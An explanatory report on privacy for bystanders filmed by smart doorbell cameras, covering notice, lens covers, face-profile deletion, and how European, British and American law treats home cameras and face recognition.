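These photograph tests don't measure how well the software finds people in the first place, which matters at a front door. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for smart glasses, covers the whole body and restores people who consent. In its most demanding detection test, it found about 87% of the people it should have covered. The wearer's head movements made the results worse, so a fixed doorbell might do better. But a pedestrian in view for 3 seconds appears in about 90 frames at 30 frames a second, and missing them in a single frame can expose their face.

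Covering the body did not make people anonymous either. MIRAGE sends simplified information about a person's pose to a cloud server. In tests, the best-equipped attacker identified the right person from such information 90% of the time before MIRAGE altered it, and 26% of the time afterwards. Nest cameras already use body size and clothing colour to recognise people when a face is hidden, so a company that blurs the courier's face would also have to stop its cameras from using those signals.

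## Telling people about the camera and acting on their refusals

Even a carefully aimed camera will record some people, and they can object only if they know it is there. The owner can give notice before someone is in view, show whether the camera is on, offer a choice about being recorded and act on a refusal. Each step is harder to carry out when the person recorded has less to do with the household.

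| Step | Dinner guest | Cleaner or nanny | Courier | Neighbour | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before they are in view | In the invitation | Before they accept the job | In the delivery instructions, if they have time to read them | In person, before the camera goes up | Only a sign they can read in time |
| Showing whether it is on | The host, a light or a lens cover | A light or a lens cover | A light at the door | A light, if they can see it from next door | A light, if they notice it |
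| A choice | Ask the host to turn it off | Ask, perhaps at some risk to the job | Leave the parcel out of view, if the owner has provided a place | Ask for a different angle | Cross the road |
| Acting on a refusal | The host can do it at once | The employer can, but may not want to | The owner can delete a profile, until the next visit | The owner can mask the garden | They rarely know whom to ask |

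### Giving notice in time

Many guests would like the host to tell them about the camera. Marky, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *You offer privacy like you offer tea*, interviewed 21 owners of smart devices and surveyed 264 people who imagined visiting a friend with such devices. Among those who owned no device that could record sound or video, 75% wanted to know about the friend's devices, compared with 53% of those who owned one. When the researchers asked how they wanted to find out, 123 people wrote that the owner should tell them, 33 mentioned notifications and only 6 mentioned signs.

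Thirteen of the 21 hosts said they never told guests, and only five always did. One host worried that telling guests would turn "neutral guests" into "sensitive guests". Sixteen had shown visitors a device, but mostly to demonstrate what it could do. A line in the invitation, such as "There's a camera in the hall, but I'll turn it off before you come", would be less awkward than explaining it at the door, and the guest would read it before the doorbell filmed them.

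Signs are more popular where there is no host. In *Exploring Smart Commercial Building Occupants' Perceptions and Notification Preferences* (2023), a study of workplaces and other commercial buildings in the United States, people generally preferred email (69%) and physical signs, while only 33% chose a mobile app. A household cannot email everyone who walks past, so on a street it has to rely on a sign.

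People have to be able to read the sign before the camera films them. The example doorbell has a 90-degree view, so it starts filming someone on the near edge of the pavement when they are 2 m short of the door. A person walking at 1.4 m a second would have to start reading 7 m before that point to have five seconds to read the sign and cross the road. From there, a 20 cm wide sign fixed flat to the wall beside the doorbell would be almost edge-on and look about 4 cm wide. Anyone who came closer to read it would have to turn towards the lens, making their face easier to recognise. Two signs on the front wall, one facing each way along the pavement, would work better.

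A sign about face recognition at the gate is too late for the courier. If the gate opens onto the pavement, it is 2 m from the doorbell, well within the recognition range of Ring's 4K cameras, so a courier who stops there to read the sign may already have a profile.

The wording of a sign matters too, because "Smile, you're on camera" does not tell people that the doorbell recognises faces. Marky, Prange and colleagues (2020), in *You just can't know about everything*, interviewed 21 young people with a technical background about visiting places with smart vacuum cleaners, fridges and lights. They left out cameras because earlier studies had covered them. The participants wanted to know what a device collected, what space it covered and why. A sign for the example doorbell could read: "This doorbell films the path and pavement and recognises faces." It should also give an email address, because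 a passer-by otherwise has no way to object.

A QR code that links to the details would help a guest more than a passer-by, who would have to stop in front of the camera to scan it. The researchers also doubted that owners would put up such stickers in their homes. One participant thought that if every office and underground station had warning signs, people would stop caring about them.

### Lights that people miss or distrust

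A light on a camera can show people nearby whether it is on. In the usual system, which Pierce and colleagues described in 2022, the light is off when the camera is off, steady green when it is on, and pulsing green when the owner is watching live. A visitor would have to know this code, and not every camera uses it. Amazon's Blink Mini, for example, shows a blue light when it records.

*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), a paper about headsets and smart glasses, cites an earlier study which found that status lights were often too subtle to make people aware they were being recorded, and that participants strongly preferred a physical shutter. A doorbell camera is easier to recognise than smart glasses, but someone walking past in sunlight could easily miss a small light on it.

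People may also doubt a light they do notice. One of the 11 people who evaluated Pierce and colleagues' designs knew of a camera installer who could manipulate the indicators. Even a light that no one has tampered with usually shows only that the camera is on, not whether it recognises faces.

### Closed Mode and the microphone

Pierce and colleagues began with about 50 ideas for protecting people near cameras and showed seven of them to the 11 participants, who included a pet sitter, a caregiver and a frequent Airbnb guest. The participants looked at descriptions and drawings, not working cameras. The team considered Closed Mode and Guest Access the most feasible of the seven.

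Closed Mode, which is for indoor cameras, uses a small motor to close two shutters over the lens. Because the shutters are white and the open lens is dark, people can tell from across a room whether the camera is closed, without knowing what any light means. They can also touch the shutters to check. The camera plays rising notes when it opens and falling notes when it closes, and can say "Camera is now closed."

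The owner can close the camera from the app or set rules that close it automatically. If the owner allows it, a guest can also close it by touching the rim. In one of the team's scenarios, a nanny notices that a camera is open and closes it by hand, and the owner gets a notification. The nanny can do this only if the owner has explained how, because nothing on the camera shows that the rim responds to touch.

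All 11 participants could think of a situation in which they would use Closed Mode, and all found the shutters a reliable sign that the camera's view was blocked. The shutters were a less convincing sign that the microphone was off. Closing the camera is meant to turn off the microphone too, but the design also allows the microphone to stay on while the shutters are closed. Only a blue light indicates this, so a guest who distrusts lights cannot tell whether the microphone is on. Some participants considered sound the greater threat to privacy because people reveal more in conversation.

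The design also has a half-open state, in which the camera does not record but watches for events such as smoke or an unfamiliar face. It could therefore analyse a guest's face while its shutters are partly closed. Some of the automatic rules also depend on face recognition, such as one that closes the camera when it detects a household member's face.

Two participants thought Closed Mode might draw too much attention to the camera. One disliked explaining cameras to guests and wanted the cameras to be less prominent. The other was a tenant who had used cameras to watch a landlord show the home to buyers. This tenant wanted a discreet camera and had less power than the landlord being recorded.

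Closed Mode is poorly suited to a front door, at least with the touch control on, because a parcel thief could close the doorbell's shutters with a fingertip just as a courier could.

### What camera owners thought of lens covers

*Manual, Hybrid, and Automatic Privacy Covers for Smart Home Cameras* (Shalawadi, Getschmann and colleagues, 2024) presents three working covers built for the Blink Mini. The manual cover slides across by hand. The hybrid cover drops over the lens when recording stops and stays there until someone lifts it. The automatic cover opens by itself after a countdown shown by a ring of lights, unless someone presses a button to keep it closed. The hybrid and automatic covers detect when the camera is active from the electricity it uses, so they do not depend on the camera's own light.

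In the study, 90 camera users watched short videos of the three covers and of a camera without one, then said how creepy and trustworthy each seemed. The study did not test the covers in people's homes.

| Camera | Average creepiness score (lower is better) | Average trust score (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | 13.1 | 46.6 |
| Manual cover | 15.9 | 43.6 |
| Hybrid cover | 18.1 | 41.2 |
| Automatic cover | 16.3 | 39.8 |

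Surprisingly, the camera without a cover did best on both measures. But when participants ranked the four cameras for their own homes, it had the worst average rank and the automatic cover had the best, although the two tied for the most first choices. Those who preferred no cover were the least worried about privacy.

The comments help explain the scores. Some participants worried that they would forget to uncover the lens or miss something during the countdown. Others did not trust a cover that could open by itself when they thought it was closed. One trusted the camera without a cover because Amazon had made it.

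These opinions of the covers come mostly from camera owners. Of the 90 participants, 71 described themselves as the main user of their cameras, and the researchers warn that this may have biased the answers towards keeping the camera working. Guests might rate the covers quite differently. Owners have some use for covers too, since 23 participants had felt the need to cover a lens at home, and one put a book in front of it. None of the three covers can completely block sound.

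### Giving guests some control

Marky, Prange and colleagues write that a visitor who does not want a device to record them can stay away, ask the owner to switch it off, or put up with it. Of their 21 participants, 20 would still visit friends with smart devices, even if the data collection made them uncomfortable.

Guest Access, the second of Pierce and colleagues' two most feasible ideas, would give visitors a fourth option. The owner invites the guest to a temporary account that shows where the cameras are and which are on. Depending on what the owner allows, the guest can turn some of them off, ask the owner to do so, or hide their own face and voice in the recordings. The owner also decides when the account expires.

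All 11 participants liked the idea of sharing camera access with guests. Several thought offering access could put a guest at ease even if the guest never used it. One imagined offering it to a visiting mother-in-law, who might not open the app but would feel more in control. They mainly worried that a guest might keep access after the visit, particularly if the guest could still turn a camera off.

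The owner would keep the final say. In one scenario, a friend staying for a few months can turn the cameras off, but the owner can turn them back on. In another, a host removes the mask from the video to prove that an Airbnb guest broke the rules.

Real hosts may offer less than this. In the 2022 interviews by Marky and colleagues, 17 of the 21 hosts wanted to stay in charge of their devices, and nine would not give up a device's main functions even for one visit. Some would turn off a device they had for convenience, but not a security camera. Six would let guests change privacy settings, but only to make them stricter. The survey participants, answering as guests, also thought it important for hosts to keep control.

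None of the hosts could remember a guest asking them to turn a device off. One of Shalawadi and colleagues' participants said, "If someone feels invaded by my smart home camera, they can leave."

Guest Access suits people who stay for a while, such as a babysitter or a friend with keys. It would not work for couriers, who would need an account with every household on their route, or for passers-by, who have nobody to invite them. Owners can give couriers a simpler choice by putting a lockable parcel box outside the camera's view.

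### Apps that find cameras or negotiate with them

Pierce and colleagues' Nearby Cameras would reach more people. It is an app that alerts its user to cameras and microphones close by, including hidden cameras and those in shops. One participant was "100%" interested in downloading it. Another would want it in an Airbnb, but thought people already expected cameras almost everywhere else.

The researchers acknowledge that the idea does not fully address legal, social and technical obstacles. The simplest version would need each camera to broadcast its presence, which someone hiding a camera would not allow. Other owners might object too. One host in the 2022 interviews did not want passers-by to be notified about the devices inside, and a burglar might find that information useful. A courier who passed 30 cameras in an eight-hour shift would get an alert every 16 minutes on average and could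 do nothing about most of them.

Automatic negotiation would go further by letting a person's phone send their preferences to the camera. This could settle some cases well. For example, if the owner wants a clip of every caller and the courier objects only to face recognition, the camera can record the courier without computing a faceprint. But if the owner wants to recognise every caller, the camera can't satisfy both, and someone has to choose the rule the software applies. Always favouring the owner would reduce the courier's refusal to a request, while always favouring the caller would let a thief refuse recognition too.

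*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* points out that people who have to state their preferences at each device must first know the device is there. A phone app that broadcast their preferences all the time would solve this, but it would leave out anyone without the app, including most children.

### What companies tell the people they record

Camera companies mostly leave it to owners to tell people about the camera and act on their refusals. In *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) examined the English-language privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands. They chose well-known brands with a range of products sold in both the United States and the European Union.

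| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy acknowledge that the product may record bystanders? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Does it give bystanders a practical way to learn about the recording and object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The researchers write that only a minority of brands mention bystanders, but their table shows that 11 of the 20 do. A "yes" in the table is easy to get. Google Nest got one for a passage that makes owners, "not Nest", responsible for obeying the law, which may require them to put up a notice or get visitors' consent. SimpliSafe's policy has a similar passage. EZVIZ requires customers to guarantee that they have the approval of anyone else whose information they submit.

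Liu and colleagues suggest that companies could help owners tell people about the camera by putting warning stickers in the box, providing consent form templates and showing a light whenever the camera records. A sticker would cost very little, though an owner would still have to put it where people could read it before the camera recorded them.

On its help page, Ring asks owners to notify the people they "choose to save" as Familiar Faces. That covers a friend the owner has named, but not a courier the system adds automatically. Ring also warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before the owner turns the feature on. An owner can ask regular guests for consent beforehand, but not a courier they have never met.

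In their 2026 study of 49 Chinese smart home apps, He and colleagues read the privacy policies and worked through the apps' settings on iPhones. Nineteen of the policies described ways to share data with other users, usually members of the household. None of the 49 policies or apps had any provisions for visitors, neighbours or passers-by.

All 49 policies covered biometric data such as faces, but none mentioned visitors or explained how the company would handle a bystander's biometric data. The researchers estimated that an adult would need between 52 and 71 minutes to read a typical policy.

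None of the apps gave bystanders a way to delete their own data, so bystanders depended on the account holder to do it. Even a willing account holder may be unable to. One app's version for townships kept residents' video indefinitely on servers run jointly with local governments, and nobody could delete it without official approval. The sample included apps for appliances such as dishwashers, where bystanders' privacy matters less, but the camera apps didn't let bystanders delete their data either.

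### Asking fifteen owners to delete one face

If a courier makes 150 stops a day and one door in ten uses face recognition, a day's round can put the courier's face in up to 15 libraries, each controlled by a different owner. The number may be lower because some cameras will not get a clear view and some libraries will be full.

The courier cannot tell which 15 doors these are, so if the round has 30 cameras, as in the earlier example, they would have to ask at all 30 doors. At two minutes a door, that would add an hour, assuming everyone was at home.

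On Ring cameras, only the account owner can delete a face profile, so the person who answers the door may not be able to do it. An owner who agrees to delete a courier's profile has to find the right face among the unnamed ones, which is easiest if the courier can give the time of the delivery.

If each owner agrees with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 agree is *a*¹⁵.

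| Chance that each owner agrees | Average number of profiles deleted | Chance that all 15 are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.003% |
| 80% | 12 | 4% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 14.25 | 46% |

Even if all 15 owners agree, Ring's system can add the courier again as a New Face at the next delivery. If the courier works the same round every Tuesday, keeping the 15 libraries clear would take 780 deletions a year. A different round on each of five working days would mean up to 75 libraries and 3,900 deletions a year.

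An owner who wants to respect the courier's refusal permanently can turn off Ring's Familiar Faces for that doorbell alone, but the doorbell will then stop recognising the owner's friends as well. Muting the courier's alerts is not a substitute, because the owner would first have to name the courier, which removes the 30-day limit.

A courier may have a legal right to deletion in some places, but that right does not ensure that the camera system will store the refusal and apply it on later visits. A company could solve most of the problem by discarding unmatched faceprints immediately, which would leave no unnamed profile to delete.

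### Why a list of refusals would hold faceprints

A central list of refusals that every camera has to check would have the same problem as Do Not Facetrack. The courier would need to refuse only once, but a camera could find them on the list only by comparing faceprints. The courier's faceprint would therefore have to be on the list, and that is the data they did not want 15 households to hold.

The list would also need to work with cameras from different companies, whose faceprints are not directly comparable. It could store a separate faceprint for each company's model, or a photograph from which new faceprints could be computed whenever a company changed its model. Storing the photograph would be more practical, but a photograph would also be more useful to a thief.

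The two obvious ways to check the list both spread face data further. If each camera sent faceprints to a central server, the server would receive one from everyone who came to a participating door, including people who had never registered. The server's operator could also work out the courier's route from the times and places of the matches. If each camera downloaded the list instead, the operator would not learn the route, but thousands of devices would hold the faceprints of people who had objected to face recognition.

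Each household could keep its own list of refusals, so that a leak from one would not expose the rest. But 15 households would then each store a permanent faceprint of the courier who refused, whereas an unnamed profile would have expired if the courier changed jobs.

A deletion request can identify a visit by its time and address instead of by a face. The delivery company usually knows when its courier reached each address, so it could ask the camera company to delete any unnamed profile created at that door within a minute or two of the delivery. It could send these requests automatically after every round, which would spare the courier the 3,900 conversations. The camera would still compute a faceprint each time, and the delivery company would have to tell the camera company where its couriers had been. This would not help passers-by, because nobody keeps a record of when they walked past.

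## Checking a home camera against European and British law

A courier who asks 15 owners to delete a face profile depends on their goodwill unless the law requires them to do it. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Both cover personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, so a recording of someone's face or voice usually counts. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is called the controller and has to follow the rules.

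An owner or regulator can check a home camera by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the camera see or hear anything beyond the owner's property?
2. What interest does it serve, and is that interest real?
3. Would a narrower view, or no sound, serve the interest just as well?
4. Do the interests of the people recorded outweigh it?
5. Does the owner give notice, delete footage on time and answer requests?
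6. Does the camera recognise faces?

If the camera covers only the owner's property, the owner can usually stop after the first question. Face recognition comes last because it needs its own legal ground, even if the camera passes the rest of the check.

### Where the household exemption stops

The GDPR does not apply to what people do as a "purely personal or household" activity, such as filming a family birthday. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a security camera after several attacks on his family's home. It filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 someone broke a window with a catapult, and the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the recording was legal, and the Czech data protection authority fined Ryneš. He argued that the household exemption covered his camera.

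The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) that the exemption did not apply. In the passage quoted by Courthouse News, the judges reasoned that a camera covering a public space "even partially" points outwards from the owner's private setting. The ruling depended on where the camera pointed, so Ryneš's entirely domestic motive did not help him. The judges added that the law still allowed for an owner's interest in protecting their family and property, so an owner who loses the exemption may keep filming but has to follow data protection rules. The case concerned an older directive, but the GDPR has the same exemption.

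Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets the same boundary. According to its *Home CCTV systems*, the law applies if a camera captures images or sound from someone else's property, a public area or a communal space. It therefore covers a doorbell camera in the shared hallway of a block of flats, even if the camera never records the street.

This test protects couriers poorly. A doorbell that films only the owner's path may fall under the exemption even if it records every delivery, whereas one that also films a strip of pavement does not. But the exemption's wording concerns the purpose of an activity, so a court could decide that some cameras fall outside it wherever they point. Pels Rijcken and Highberg's *Advisering aan de VNG inzake de gewenste beperking van het gebruik* (2025), a report for the association of Dutch municipalities, gives one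 possible reason. A smart doorbell usually sends its recordings to an outside company, which makes it doubtful that the use is purely personal.

The household exemption protects only the camera's owner. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing.

### Whether a real interest requires this view

Most owners outside the exemption can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent from the people they film. The interest must be real, the filming must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people filmed must not outweigh it. Pels Rijcken and Highberg base this test on court rulings and on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

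The first condition is fairly easy to meet. In a 2020 case before the Council of State, a high Dutch administrative court, two people had filmed their gate and part of the public road. They pointed to an incident involving eggs, which they had not reported to the police. Pels Rijcken and Highberg quote the court's conclusion that this was enough to show a real interest. The court also accepted the view of the road, because someone outside the boundary could cause damage and only people close to the boundary were fully visible. It helped that the owners deleted footage after two weeks, protected the recorder with a password and logged attempts to open the app.

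Necessity is harder to show. An owner should first consider a fence, better lighting or stronger locks, and should not film the street if one of these would work as well. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gave two examples in 2016. A supermarket could not film the street to catch shoplifters, because it had not shown why cameras inside the shop would not be enough. A jeweller could film a small area outside the door, because robbers had been putting on disguises there. A doorbell owner worried about parcels has less reason to film the street, since they mainly need to see the step.

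*Do doorbell cameras infringe on privacy?*, by Fruytier Lawyers in Business, describes a Dutch case in which two neighbours in Zeeland-West-Brabant accused each other of spying. The judge accepted their ordinary cameras because the sound was off and black masks hid the road and the other neighbour's land. One neighbour's doorbell also had a mask over the other's land, but it still showed the road, the square in front of the houses and a home across the square, so the judge ordered its owner to fit a privacy cap or pay a penalty.

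The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gives owners a stricter rule than the courts have applied. A minister summarised the rule in a written answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), saying that a camera may film only the owner's property and not the pavement. Pels Rijcken and Highberg conclude that owners may film the "unavoidable part" of the street. The AP's rule is safer for owners to follow, but the Council of State's decision shows that breaking it is not always illegal.

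In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this part of the test. It created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, for which a controller no longer has to weigh its interest against other people's. The processing must still be necessary. All the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Video surveillance (including guidance for organisations using CCTV)*. But the ICO is reviewing its guidance on home cameras, which tells owners to show that their interests outweigh the intrusion. Owners would be wise to keep doing so until the review is finished.

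### What the Oxford court decided about Ring cameras

The best-known British case is *Fairhurst v Woodard*, decided by the County Court at Oxford in 2021. Mary Fairhurst and Jon Woodard lived two doors apart in Thame, with a shared driveway beside Fairhurst's house. Woodard had a Ring doorbell, a Ring camera on a shed facing the car park, and another looking down the driveway from the end wall of the house between theirs.

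Judge Melissa Clarke treated the cameras differently:

| Recording | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell video | Lawful | It would usually catch Fairhurst only incidentally, as she walked past on a public street |
| Driveway camera video | Unlawful | It covered Fairhurst's gate, garden and parking spaces, but none of Woodard's property |
| Sound from the doorbell, shed and driveway cameras | Unlawful | It reached much further than the video, and crime prevention did not require it |

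Woodard said the driveway camera helped to protect his cars, but the judge found that a camera focused closely on the cars would have done that. Even if the wider view had been necessary, Fairhurst's right to come and go and receive visitors without being filmed would have outweighed it.

The evidence on sound came from a test in which a solicitor walked away from a Ring doorbell while counting from one to ten at a conversational volume. The app picked up the words reliably to about 68 feet (21 m). At its lowest sensitivity, the doorbell reliably detected motion only to 17 feet (about 5 m). It could therefore record a conversation even if the speakers were too far away to trigger the camera and did not know it was there. The judge noted that most public CCTV works without sound and that a microphone with a shorter range would have been less intrusive. Ring owners could not turn off the sound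 when the dispute began, but they have been able to since 2020, so leaving it on is now harder to justify.

Fairhurst won partly because of how Woodard behaved. He had falsely described working cameras as dummies, which breached the duty to be open about collecting data, and his threats amounted to harassment. A neighbour who had the same cameras but was honest about them and made no threats might have lost only on the driveway camera and the audio recording.

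The county court's decision does not bind other courts, though Liu and colleagues call it an important precedent. Fairhurst's separate claim that the filming was a nuisance failed because of a Court of Appeal ruling about a viewing platform at the Tate gallery. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2023, so a neighbour under constant observation might have a better chance with a nuisance claim today.

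### Signs, storage and requests

An owner whose camera passes the test still has duties. The ICO tells owners to let people know about the camera, for example with a sign, and to delete footage regularly. A sign does not make excessive filming lawful. Pels Rijcken and Highberg note, citing the EDPB, that a sign alone does not mean passers-by should reasonably expect to be filmed.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. In its guidelines on video devices, the EDPB says a few days should be enough in most cases and that keeping footage for more than 72 hours needs a stronger justification. Dutch police use a longer guideline of 28 days, according to DutchNews.nl's *Many video doorbell owners are keeping recordings for too long* (2026), and the law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne gives the same figure as the usual maximum for images of the street. An owner may keep a clip of a break-in for longer,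 but that does not justify keeping all the others.

People in the footage can ask for a copy, ask the owner to delete it or object to the recording. British owners usually have one calendar month to reply. They don't always have to agree. An owner with a strong reason to film, such as preventing crime, can continue after an objection. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, thinks forcing an owner to move a camera is unlikely to be fair. The Dutch *Stappenplan camera bij huis* (2023), a step-by-step plan for owners, advises them to try adjusting the camera if a neighbour complains, and to consider removing it if that is not enough.

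### When a face becomes biometric data

An ordinary clip of the courier is personal data but not biometric data. A face image becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can identify the person, for example by computing a faceprint. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone, as face recognition does, unless a specific exception applies. Person detection does not identify anyone, so it falls under the ordinary rules for personal data.

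Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, a controller that stores a faceprint to notice when the same person returns is uniquely identifying that person, with or without a name. The courier's profile C in the earlier example was used this way. The guidelines therefore count against any argument by a company that an unnamed profile identifies nobody.

Deleting unmatched faceprints immediately would not solve the legal problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when important guests arrive. Those guests have agreed, but the system has to scan everyone else to find them, so the EDPB considers it unlawful unless all the other guests have agreed too. A doorbell that scans callers to find the owner's friends works the same way. EDPB guidance does not bind British owners, but the UK GDPR has the same definition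 of biometric data.

Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions to the ban. An owner's wish to prevent burglary may therefore justify filming a courier but not creating a faceprint of them. British law does have an exception for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but it requires a substantial public interest and normally a written policy. A feature that announces friends and dog walkers would be unlikely to qualify. Dutch law has a narrow exception for security, but Security Management's *Cameratoezicht* still describes face recognition cameras as almost always illegal in the Netherlands. The main exception an owner can rely on is explicit consent.

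The ICO tells British owners that home CCTV will rarely require consent. This is right for ordinary video, but the guidance does not mention face recognition, so an owner who reads only that page might think the advice also covers Familiar Faces.

### Why a passer-by can hardly consent

Explicit consent has to be a clear statement from someone who knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse without suffering for it. It also has to come before the software computes the faceprint. A friend can consent by email before a visit. A passer-by would have to stop outside the house, find out what the doorbell does and tell the owner they agree before the camera gets a clear view of their face. According to the EDPB, walking past a sign is not enough.

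The camera may recognise a courier before they reach the door and can be asked for consent. Their consent would be freely given only if they could deliver the parcel just as easily without being recognised. A nanny has time to read a consent form but may fear losing the job if they refuse to sign it.

Consent would work better if the camera computed faceprints only when it detected an enrolled friend's phone, because most strangers would then not need to consent.

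### Whether the owner or the company is the controller

If the courier's faceprint is unlawful, the camera's owner, the company or both may be responsible. Liu and colleagues report that under Ring's European terms, the owner is the controller and Ring is only a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. They call owners "amateur controllers", who have legal duties but little support, and suggest that owners and companies may in practice be joint controllers.

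There is a good case for treating the owner as a controller, because the owner chooses where the doorbell points and whether to turn on recognition. In the Oxford case, nobody disputed that Woodard was a controller. Ring was not a party, so the judge did not have to decide whether it shared responsibility.

But Ring also makes decisions that owners cannot change, such as saving new faces automatically and setting the 30-day rule for unnamed ones. In separate guidance on controllers, the EDPB treats whose data to process and how long to keep it as decisions for the controller. Ring could reply that many processors offer a standard service, and that a customer who turns it on has approved how it works. That argument is more convincing when the customer is a business with a legal department than when it is someone setting up a doorbell on a phone.

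Joint control probably better describes the library of unnamed faces, though a court could disagree. A company is more clearly a controller when it uses recordings for its own purposes, such as training software on donated clips. People can exercise their rights against any joint controller, so if the company is one, the courier could send it a single request instead of asking at 15 doors.

### Applying the check to the example doorbell

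In the first example, face recognition is off. The owner has left the sound on, put up no sign and chosen to keep clips for 180 days.

| Question | Answer for the example doorbell | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does it go beyond the property? | Yes, it films the pavement 2 m away | Follow data protection law |
| Is there a real interest? | Probably, especially after thefts or damage nearby | Write down the reason |
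| Would less do? | Partly | Turn off the sound and mask as much of the street as possible |
| Do other people's interests outweigh it? | Probably not for people briefly walking past | Check that no neighbour's window or garden is in view |
| Are notice, storage and replies in order? | No | Put up a sign, shorten storage and reply to requests within a month |

Sound recording is the clearest problem. If the doorbell's microphone reached 21 m, as in the Oxford evidence, and each house in the terrace was 5 m wide, it could pick up conversations at about four front doors on either side. Cutting storage from 180 days to 28 would reduce stored visits from 1,440 to 224, but the EDPB would still expect a reason for keeping those.

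Masking the pavement is more awkward because it would also hide callers' faces until they were almost at the door. A British owner could reasonably cite the Oxford ruling to justify leaving some pavement visible. A Dutch owner would need to explain why filming that part was unavoidable, and might have to fit a lens cap or move the camera.

With face recognition turned on, the doorbell would probably fail the check, because the owner would need explicit consent from everyone whose face the software measured. The 50 people with profiles might all agree, but a new courier or a passer-by who glanced at the door would not have had the chance to consent.

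The owner could try to bring the camera back under the household exemption by masking everything beyond the property and turning off sound recording. The doorbell would then record only people on the owner's path, but the Ryneš ruling does not settle whether the exemption covers face recognition there. Even if the exemption applied, the company would still need a lawful basis for any processing it controls.

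### The Smart Doorbell Check

The Smart Doorbell Check is a friendlier Dutch alternative to legal action, created by a group of cities, universities and privacy campaigners. The AMS Institute, an Amsterdam research institute in the group, suggests that owners do the check with their neighbours. Owners check whether the camera points away from the neighbours' property, whether privacy settings make passers-by invisible, whether the camera records only their own home and garden, and whether the neighbour knows about the settings and is happy with them. An owner who can answer yes to all four gets a sticker to put beside the doorbell.

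The Check is stricter than the courts about filming the street, but it does not directly cover sound, storage or face recognition. A doorbell that recognises every visiting courier could therefore still earn a sticker, which has no legal force.

*De “Slimme” Deurbel?!* (2026) reports that the Slimme Deurbellen Consortium distributed 10,000 flyers and held 20 conversations during its trial, but received fewer than ten requests for stickers. Some requests came from addresses that had not received a flyer, which the group took as a sign of demand. Half the people it spoke to liked the idea of discussing doorbells with their neighbours. The group also tested a lens that blurs people in the background while keeping the caller recognisable. It worked well by day but not yet in the dark.

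### Who enforces the rules

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) had never fined anyone over a doorbell camera by March 2026, according to DutchNews.nl. If it investigated, it might find owners keeping footage too long. Among private owners who had registered a camera that films the street with the police, one in three kept footage for longer than the 28-day guideline.

The AP received 553 complaints about home cameras in 2025, of which 484 concerned neighbours' cameras in general and 69 were listed specifically under doorbells, according to the AP breakdown in *Deurbelcamera's, burenruzie of massasurveillance* (Heijungs, 2026). DutchNews.nl reports 550 complaints about doorbell cameras that year, but most of them were about other kinds of home camera. The total rose by about half from 2024, when the AP received 370 complaints about private cameras, according to Security Management's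 *AP wil preventieve aanpak deurbelcamera's*.

Heijungs, who directs the AP's supervision work, says a complaint is often part of an escalated quarrel between neighbours and rarely contains enough evidence to show whether the filming is lawful. Investigating that takes a lot of staff time. The AP considers it unrealistic to check every doorbell camera and has asked manufacturers to ship cameras with privacy-friendly settings.

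Other regulators have similar limits. In *Beslissing 153/2023* (2023), Belgium's Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit dropped a case about a neighbour's camera, partly because it lacked the means to investigate every such complaint. The ICO says that in most cases it can't or won't make an owner move a camera or delete a recording. Complaints that need a detailed look currently wait up to 40 weeks for a case officer.

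Landlords can sometimes act more directly. *Rechter grijpt in bij burentwist over camera* (2024), a Dutch newspaper report, describes a case in which a judge ordered a tenant to remove several cameras because they broke the terms of the tenancy. The housing association also cited the neighbours' privacy, but the contract let it decide whether to allow cameras at all.

People without a landlord to turn to may have to go to court themselves. Fairhurst could see the cameras and had one neighbour to sue, but the courier would first have to find out which 15 households held a profile.

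## Checking face recognition against American and Canadian law

If the example doorbell were in the United States, its owner could probably film the pavement legally. The country has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and its privacy law mostly protects people in places where they can reasonably expect privacy. A courier on a front path is in plain view of the street. But states punish people who secretly film into bedrooms and bathrooms. Several, including Washington, Maryland and Illinois, also generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to its recording, so an owner can break the law by recording sound even when the video is legal.

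Faceprints raise a separate legal question because a person watching from a window cannot produce one. Some states and one city have laws that apply when software measures a face. It may therefore be legal for a camera owner to keep a clip of a courier but illegal for the company to compute a faceprint from it.

Canadian law has a similar effect but works differently. The federal privacy law exempts what individuals do for purely personal or domestic purposes, including most uses of home cameras, but it applies to the companies that process the recordings.

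### What each law requires

| Place | What triggers the law | Whose consent | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | Collecting a scan of face geometry | The person scanned, in writing and beforehand | The person scanned | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if higher |
| Texas (2009) | Capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose | The person scanned, after being told | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
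| Washington (2017) | Enrolling a biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose | The person enrolled, though notice or a way to prevent later commercial use may be enough | Attorney general | Civil penalties |
| Washington (2023) | Collecting biometric data, which the law treats as health data | The person it describes, unless they requested a service that needs it | Attorney general and individuals | For individuals, actual damages, which a court can increase |
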